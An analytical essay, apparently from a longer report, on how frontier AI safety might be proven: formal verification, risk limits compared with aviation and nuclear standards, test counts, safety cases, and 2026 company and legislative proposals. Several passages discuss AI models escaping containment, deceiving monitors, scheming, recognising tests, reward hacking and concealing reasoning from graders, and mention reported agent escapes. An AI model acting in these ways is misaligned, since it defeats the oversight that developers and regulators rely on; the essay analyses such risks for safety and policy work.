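They reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't specific to theirs. They add that AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. Both points are fair. But a developer who trains a model on an imperfect goal can notice bad behaviour and correct it, whereas people may stop looking for problems once a system is certified against an imperfect specification. The authors themselves warn that a measure of harm can work well in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

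### Biology, physics and the size of neural networks

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a 2024 critique, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that proposals that depend on detailed models of biology would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

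DNA synthesis shows where this objection applies. A machine that provably refuses to make any sequence on a list of known pathogens is a realistic goal, because the proof only involves comparing sequences. Proving that it would refuse anything dangerous would require a model of how unfamiliar sequences affect the human body. Screening against a list could help with the known weapons in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, but it would do little against the new ones in CB-2.

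Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. They add that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require predicting the world well. If a system can do that, they argue, people should be able to build accurate enough models too.

That argument omits an important difference between an attacker, who needs only one working plan and can find it by trial and error, and a verifier, who has to rule out every harmful outcome. A system might also be very good at predicting the world even if no one can turn its knowledge into a model that experts can audit.

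Their broadest reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because a regulator can challenge an assumption that a developer has written down. But the assumption may still be false, and a test on real users can reveal something nobody thought to include in the model.

How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a developer has proved that a system is safe over *n* steps, and the model fails with a probability of at most *ε* at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the probability that the system will be safe in the real world is then at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. The insulin pump makes 105,120 decisions a year. If its model fails at most once in a million decisions, the guaranteed probability of a safe year is only about 90%, even if the proof is flawless. Raising that to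 99.9% would require a model that fails no more than about once in a hundred million decisions. The engineers have to get the model's failure rate from evidence about patients, because the proof doesn't provide it.

The true risk may be much lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. The pump can also check for signs that its model has failed, such as glucose falling faster than the model allows, and switch to a simpler backup. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such monitoring and a limit on how long a system may run before it is verified again.

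*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's more general worry that a proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". This worry seems less serious, because known physics is extremely accurate under ordinary conditions and a specification can require the system to stay within them. Even with a perfect theory of physics, a verifier would also need detailed facts about human cells to determine whether a molecule is toxic.

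Frontier models are also so large that nobody can prove much directly about how they will behave. The pump avoids this problem by checking the network's requests, and Dalrymple and colleagues hope to do the same elsewhere. They compare this to chess, where the rules are far simpler than a program that plays well. A checker can confirm that each move is legal without analyzing how the program selected it. But this helps only if people can write the rules, and nobody has written them for giving advice. The plan to turn a network into verified code works only if researchers can extract the network's methods. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI system may need human-level intelligence before it can explain its own knowledge in code, and that this may be too late. They would therefore also use a separate AI system to study the network from outside.

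Some theorists claim that proof of safety is impossible in principle. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that a system can't be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once under the paper's strict definitions. A safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one that people assume is safe, and a generally intelligent system always matches or exceeds human ability. A developer can avoid the conflict by promising less. The insulin pump, for example, doesn't have to match human ability at everything.

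An older argument comes from computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot work out. Results in this field show that no single procedure can correctly judge every possible program. An engineer can still design a particular program so that a proof is possible, and a verifier can reject any program it cannot decide on. According to *CSER's Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a research centre in Cambridge, many popular accounts took the argument to rule out designing safe complex AI.

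Cost is probably a bigger obstacle than impossibility. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but argues that it could not compete as a replacement for generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect costs to fall once developers can reuse specifications and proof methods. That is plausible for firewalls or power grids, where the same requirements apply to many systems, but less so for an assistant that users keep putting to new uses.

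### The work in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have become much better at writing proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and by 2023 people had used it to prove more than 100,000 theorems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in November 2025, used Lean to solve three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In mathematics the statement to prove is usually exact already, but for software somebody still has to write it and check that it means what they intended.

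The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, runs Safeguarded AI, the largest programme based on these ideas. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

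The programme has since changed direction twice. ARIA dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems for the work and moved the plan's £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought the tools could help train better models, because an AI system can't satisfy a proof checker by passing a few test cases, which makes reward hacking harder.

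In her May 2026 plan, Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Better AI has made proofs easier to produce, but ARIA has become less hopeful that governments will soon require them for powerful AI.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. A verified container for an AI agent would be useful to any lab, but the proof would cover only the container, not what the agent does with the access it has.

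No leading lab has based its decision to release a frontier model on a proof that the model is safe. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't require one, and nobody has yet written a world model and a specification that could support such a proof for a general assistant.

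## How small must the risk be, and who must show it?

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors accept a small chance of disaster rather than require mathematical proof of safety. They make the manufacturer or operator show that the chance is small enough. Two of the stricter standards proposed for frontier AI, a numerical risk limit and a safety case required in advance, follow the same practice.

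### Limits for aircraft, reactors and AI

American and European aviation regulators want any system failure that would usually destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. The European guidance bases this number on past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused around a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, and divided the limit equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

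Other limits apply to a year of operation rather than an hour.

| Activity | Harm | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | One system failure that would usually destroy the aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| American nuclear reactor | Severe damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| British nuclear site | An accident that kills 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 a year, with an objective of 1 in 10 million |
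| British industry in general | Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year; regulators usually ask for nothing more below 1 in a million |
| Frontier AI, as Stuart Russell proposes | Loss of human control | 1 in 100 million a year |

If losing control of AI killed all 8 billion people alive, Russell's limit of a one-in-a-hundred-million annual risk would still amount to 80 expected deaths a year. A 1% risk would amount to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War.

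Russell's limit is strict on the risk to any one person but looks lax when measured in expected deaths. The individual risk it allows is a hundred times lower than the level at which British regulators usually stop asking for further reductions. But a British nuclear site that just met its objective, and whose accidents killed exactly a hundred people, would cause one expected death every 100,000 years. Even if every nuclear site in the world carried that risk, the total would be far below the 80 expected deaths a year that Russell's limit allows.

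Russell's limit also leaves out the benefits of AI. If better AI would save ten million lives a year, the invented figure used earlier for the harm of a halt, then getting it a year sooner would be worth a 0.125% risk of killing everyone, which is 125,000 times Russell's limit. But this calculation counts only people alive today and assumes that a company may risk everyone's lives whenever the average result is favourable. Regulators don't normally let a factory endanger its neighbours on that basis.

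A limit also has to specify whether it applies to each developer or to all of them together. If ten developers were each allowed a risk of one in a hundred million, the total could reach one in ten million. Risks also add up over time. At Russell's limit, the chance of losing control at some point in a century would be one in a million, but at 1% a year it would be 63%.

Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project who considered before the first test in 1945 whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million.

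Tegmark has also tried to estimate part of the risk. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, treats the supervision of an AI system as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. Both have ratings like those in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. The paper also allows for a chain of intermediate systems, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. Even with such a chain, its estimates of the chance of successful oversight at a 400-point gap ranged from about 9% to 52%, depending on the game. How well these estimates apply to real AI systems depends on how closely the games resemble real oversight, and nobody knows how large the gap in ratings would be.

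### How many clean tests would it take?

A developer might try to show that a model meets a limit by testing it many times without a failure. Suppose the model fails each trial independently with probability *p*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. If *pn* is 3, this chance is about 5%, and it is lower still if the failure rate is above 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

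The table shows how many trials that takes, and how long they would last if each took an hour and the developer ran a thousand at once.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half, to about 4.7 million for a limit of one in a million.

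Russell's limit is even harder to test because it covers a whole year of use rather than a single task. By the same calculation, a developer would need 300 million years of use without a failure to show that the annual risk was below one in a hundred million. Showing that it was below 1% would still take 300 years. Running many copies at once reduces the time needed, but each simulated year has to represent everything the model would do in a real one.

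The trials must also resemble real use, or the bound applies only to the test. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model may refuse a request at first, then give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context. A million single-prompt trials would miss this failure, and they wouldn't help much if the model could tell it was being tested.

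Attackers are a further problem because they don't choose their inputs at random. The absolute-value program in the previous section fails on only one input in 4.3 billion, but an attacker who knows about the flaw will send that input every time.

Engineers usually estimate the probability of a very rare accident by dividing it into steps and estimating each one, rather than by testing for the whole accident directly. Suppose a model tries to escape its test environment once in a thousand runs, the containment fails once in a thousand attempts, and the monitors miss one escape in a hundred. If the three are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is one in a hundred million per run. A developer could check each of the three numbers with a few thousand trials.

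The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. A model clever enough to break the containment is probably also better than average at deceiving the monitors. If the containment and the monitors each fail one time in ten against such a model, the chance rises a thousandfold, to one in 100,000. Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure, and it is worse when the cause is a system that looks for weaknesses.

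Software causes similar trouble in aviation. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that it was infeasible to test software for long enough to demonstrate the failure rates that aircraft require. Aviation regulators therefore do not ask for a measured failure rate for each program. Instead, they require developers to specify, review and test code more thoroughly when the consequences of a failure would be worse. Aviation is one of the industries most often held up as a model for AI, and it uses numerical failure rates for the aircraft as a whole but relies on a disciplined development process for software, where it cannot measure them.

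### Can anyone put a number on an AI catastrophe?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no accident record to base estimates on, and experts' guesses vary widely. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and the British government's AI safety institute, puts the probability of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mikita Balesni, one of the three fired, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans at more than 10%. The News comments that nobody can test such predictions.

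For a strict limit, though, a rough number may be enough. If the danger is spread evenly over twenty years, a total risk of 10% comes to about 0.5% a year, and 50% comes to more than 3% a year. These are about 500,000 and 3.4 million times Russell's limit. Someone who thought both researchers were exaggerating a thousandfold would still put the risk hundreds of times above that limit. The disagreement would, however, determine whether the risk met a looser limit, such as 0.1% a year.

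More seriously, a number can create false confidence. In 1975 the US government published the first large study to calculate the risk of reactor accidents from the failure rates of parts. A review three years later concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and the year after that a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Worldwide, five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage in around 20,000 reactor-years of operation. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, compared with the American target of one per 10,000, although many of the reactors were older designs and only one of the five was in the United States. Engineers could at least correct their calculations after each accident, which would be impossible after human extinction.

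People who refuse to put a number on acceptable risk still accept some risk. When a company decides that a model's benefits justify its dangers, that decision makes sense only if the risk is below some level. Two executives can both call a risk "acceptable" when one means one in a thousand and the other means one in a hundred million, and they may never discover that they disagree. Writing the number down lets other people challenge it, though it doesn't make the number more accurate.

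*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise in which companies set risk limits as a matter of principle, use them to choose capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test. It also argues that regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

Suppose, for illustration, that the limit on the risk of a biological attack aided by a model is one in a thousand per year, and experts think twenty people a year would try. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most one in 20,000. Staff would have to decide what laboratory trial result corresponds to that figure, and they might well get it wrong. But they would at least be trying to find a specific number, whereas the companies' current thresholds depend on whether a model helps "significantly".

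### Claim, argument and evidence

British nuclear regulation introduced formal safety cases in 1965. The offshore oil industry followed in 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Under this system the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and explains why its choice is good enough.

A safety case has three parts. The claim is what the developer wants to show, for example that a coding agent will not take control of the company's computers. The evidence is test results, records and data. The argument, which is the easiest part to leave out, explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, 10,000 tests without an escape support the claim only if the developer can also argue that the tests were hard enough, that the agent was trying to escape, and that real use offers no easier way out.

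*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups the possible arguments that an AI system is safe by why it would not cause a catastrophe.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. This is the simplest kind of safety argument and was the usual one while models were weak. To support it, the developer gives the model its best chance at tasks that the harm would require and shows that it fails. The argument stops working as models improve, and OpenAI can no longer use it for Astra and cyberattacks.

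In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to do harm. The developer can test this by having a model or a team of experts play the attacker. Trustworthiness is harder to argue for, because the developer must show that the model would not cause harm even though it could. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of that, since a model with bad aims could behave well while people were watching. Clymer and colleagues add a fourth kind of argument, for the future, in which people rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

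Real safety cases mix these arguments. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four claims that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, will check at OpenAI:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

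The first three claims support trustworthiness, and the fourth supports control in case the others are wrong. Each claim still needs its own evidence. The third, for example, depends on how much of the model's internal use anyone has reviewed.

### What safety engineers think of AI safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan accuse AI researchers of using the term "safety case" while leaving out most of the method. The three work on safety assurance, the field that developed the method, and they favor applying it to AI. People usually justify safety cases by their success in dangerous industries. The three argue that this justification loses its force if the AI version leaves out what made safety cases work there.

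Their main complaint is that the AI literature mostly treats a safety case as a justification written once the model is finished. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and update it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The calculation above supports them, since no practical number of test flights could establish a rate of one in a billion.

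Feakins and colleagues also find errors in the arguments themselves. In one published template, a claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument to connect the two. Other proposals would turn individual safety cases into fixed rules, which the method exists to avoid. Feakins and colleagues also question the focus on catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues count a harm as catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it can do that much damage, and who decides this.

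A bad safety case can be worse than none. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people who compiled it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed the plane. Engineers call this "paper safety". AI companies may be especially prone to it, because a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to find its own safety case convincing.

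Feakins and colleagues also discuss residual risk, the risk that remains after every precaution. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Even 1% is ten thousand times one in a million, so somebody has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulation requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

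Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle can handle the problem that extinction seems infinitely bad, but it is hard to see how. No precaution against an infinite harm is ever disproportionate, so the developer would never reach a point where it may stop adding precautions. If the harm is enormous but finite, someone still needs a rough probability to judge whether a precaution is proportionate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. Whether doubling that extra computation would be worthwhile depends on how much risk it would remove. British regulators also apply the principle to risks below a fixed upper limit and normally forbid any activity above it, whatever it costs to stop. A safety case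 for a catastrophic risk therefore works much better with a risk limit.

### What OpenAI has promised

On 28 September 2026, eight days after a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star". It doubted that it could yet make a safety case as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

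*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in detail. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check the case. If a newly found security flaw undermines the case, OpenAI pauses every affected run.

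The technical guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends that developers track how often a model recognises a test and set the rates that would block further progress. It also advises them to hide the model's written reasoning from the automatic graders, because a grader that could see the reasoning might teach the model to conceal it.

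OpenAI's statements since then have very different degrees of force.

| Requirement | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| Slow or stop work that poses "an unacceptable safety risk" | A commitment from 9 September, without a number |
| Written safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues | OpenAI says this should be required, and was putting its guidelines into practice internally |
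| Documentation as rigorous as a full safety case | An aspiration in September; in November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases |
| A safety review before internal use and another before release | In force by 18 November |
| Proof of sufficient safeguards before any developer passes an agreed level of capability | A proposal to the industry, from 30 November |

The commitment in the first row comes from *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. He also wrote that developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate effective safeguards. But OpenAI decides what counts as unacceptable, so an outsider could hardly ever show that it had broken the commitment.

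The September guidelines are more useful because they apply before any harm occurs. They would have given staff a formal reason to stop a risky run. OpenAI had previously improvised, as in August, when it held its largest run until smaller experiments had produced "more evidence of alignment". The guidelines also partly address Feakins and colleagues' complaint, since they extend safety cases back into training. But they apply only to reinforcement learning, after pretraining has given the model most of its abilities. And Feakins and colleagues advise against making a separate case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next.

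In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought the guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today" if it carried them out in full, but he doubted they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. He would give vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff as well as senior managers, and he would count a model's attempt to escape as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. The second change seems particularly important because, if only successful escapes count, good containment could hide a model's repeated attempts.

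### Who should carry the burden of proof?

The burden of proof can matter more than the limit. Suppose a regulator will accept a failure rate of one in a thousand, and a developer has run 300 trials without a failure. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 1%, so there is no way to tell from these trials whether the model meets the limit. The developer can go ahead if the regulator has to prove danger, but must first run another 2,700 trials if it has to prove safety itself.

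There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They have the model, the training records and the staff who understand them, and they profit from going ahead. If a regulator had to prove danger, developers would benefit from testing less, because they would produce less evidence against themselves. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

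The main objection is that a strict burden of proof combined with a strict risk limit amounts to a halt. No company could now show that its annual risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, so Russell's standard would probably stop the development of superintelligence until somebody found much better methods. People who consider the danger remote will find this absurd. Unlike under MIRI's treaty, though, a developer could still earn permission with good enough evidence. The regulator could also ask for less evidence about a small model, or about a minor change to a model with a long record of safe use.

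OpenAI now accepts part of the principle. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. The idea builds on an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would apply. The November proposal also leaves open how limits would be enforced and what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*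 (2026). Until these questions are settled, the companies would be judging their own safety or each other's.

The security researcher Sean Heelan thinks that OpenAI still has the wrong default in practice. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the company's position is that its reinforcement learning must take place and that it will try to minimise incidents. Heelan would expect training to be allowed only if the company can guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems. If that is hard to guarantee, he considers it the lab's problem.

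Mowshowitz is less strict about small accidents. He would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so. This approach works for lorries and chemical plants, whose owners can compensate the people they harm. It fails if the damage has no upper bound, because no company could pay for a ruined internet, and nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction.

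## Which proposals lie between current practice and a halt?

Most of the intermediate proposals date from 2026, and several come from the companies themselves. The proposals differ most in who, if anyone, could stop a developer. The table lists them roughly from mildest to strictest.

| Measure | What it adds to the companies' own frameworks | Who could stop a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing laws | Published frameworks, incident reports, some audits | The EU can take a model off its market; California and New York can fine |
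| White House Accord | A promise of outside auditors | Nobody |
| The employees' letter | Work on the tools for a slowdown | Nobody yet |
| Altman and Brockman's essay | Shared limits on capability | Not stated |
| Amodei's five principles | Compulsory tests, a waiting period and safety thresholds | An American agency |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | International audits above a set size of training run | A network of government institutes |
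| Sanders and Casar's bill | An American pause, then federal approval, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | A new federal department |

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and sets the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

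SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still writes them and may revise them if it publishes its reasons. A company can also promise the state less than it promises the public, because it can write a separate document for each. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also keeps a separate document for legal purposes.

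New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, though it allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would also have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated that clause away. Illinois goes further than either state by requiring outside audits. Anthropic supported all three states' bills, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

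The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the European market. None of the three American states has a power that strong, but it doesn't let the Commission stop a training run in California.

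The reporting duty also has a gap. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be partly responsible, because the duty depends on how one reads the definition of a serious incident. The definition focuses on harm such as death or serious damage to property, so a company could argue that an AI agent's escape doesn't count if it did little damage.

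Federal measures in the United States are voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June 2026 President Trump set up a process for companies to share models with the government before release. In September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside auditors but is not enforceable in court. Amodei welcomed the Accord, but according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) he argued that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its commitments.

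### The employees' letter and OpenAI's limits

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, on the grounds that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Because the letter doesn't call for an actual slowdown, it was easy for people with very different views to sign, and it commits them to very little. Still, research on how to verify a slowdown would be useful to both MIRI and Amodei.

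*People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay by Altman and Brockman, goes further and proposes a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control an AI system far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. Under most standards, capability is acceptable once the safeguards are good enough, but Altman and Brockman treat a very large gap in intelligence as a danger in itself.

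OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Models read text in short pieces called tokens. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*th token that actually comes next, its perplexity over *N* tokens is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*). A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

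One advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that researchers can often predict it from much smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A regulator could therefore estimate before a training run whether the model would cross a perplexity threshold, which nobody can do reliably for a threshold based on the ability to build a weapon.

However, different companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare. Suppose two models give a 100-word passage the same total probability, e^(−260). If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 100, the first reports a perplexity of 7.4 and the second 13.5. A regulator could correct for this by counting characters instead of tokens, but would also have to choose a test text that no company had used in training. More seriously, perplexity doesn't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, which Pachocki acknowledges, according to InfoCom.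 A company could stay under the limit in pretraining and then make the model much more capable through reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations.

The 2026 essay says less about enforcement than OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman and Brockman also co-wrote. The earlier document suggested capping the yearly growth of frontier capability and proposed an international authority, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect systems and restrict their use. The 2026 essay proposes no authority. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a great deal, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

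### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Amodei published his outline a few hours before OpenAI's essay. It would give an American agency powers that no government now has over frontier training. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks before it starts training a new frontier model and before it uses the model internally, as well as before release. It would have to disclose serious incidents.
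- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or outsiders they license would test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its training or its internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- **A waiting period.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. The agency could extend the wait.
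- **Safety thresholds.** Once models reached a given level of capability, the authorities could block training or deployment unless the company met the matching standards of safety and security.

Another version of the last principle would limit how much computation companies use to make models more capable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei prefers capability thresholds and would have the agency set them.

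The waiting period is much longer than the 14 days that Anthropic is trying on its own. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose automation let a company train each new generation of models in ten days, but only with the help of the previous generation. With a 14-day wait, the company could still produce about 15 generations a year. A 60-day wait would reduce that to five, and a 90-day wait to fewer than four.

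The wait limits how often a company can repeat the process, but each new generation could still be a very large improvement. The agency would also have to define "significantly more capable", or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. The safety thresholds would have to deal with both problems.

The outline doesn't specify how much risk is "unacceptable". It also seems to divide the burden of proof. The authorities would apparently have to find a danger before they could act under the testing principle, while a company that had reached the threshold would need adequate safeguards before it could continue. The threshold principle therefore comes close to requiring a safety case in advance, and a law could fully require one by making the company prove that its safeguards were adequate.

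Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that the states can exceed in most areas. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule.

### What embedded evaluators have been able to see

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that has gone furthest in practice. Evaluators who work inside a company may be able to tell whether it ignores its own monitoring or internally uses a more dangerous model than the one it supplies for testing. Ordinary evaluators can't, because they test only the model the company supplies.

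Anthropic gave six METR employees internal access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic may ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

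METR has since published its estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Associated Press reports that METR based the estimate on internal data and staff interviews, and that it attributes much of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out from a system card, and it is directly relevant to whether a slowdown is necessary.

OpenAI has been more restrictive. In a pilot over the summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. Soni and Mehraj write in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently say what it had removed.

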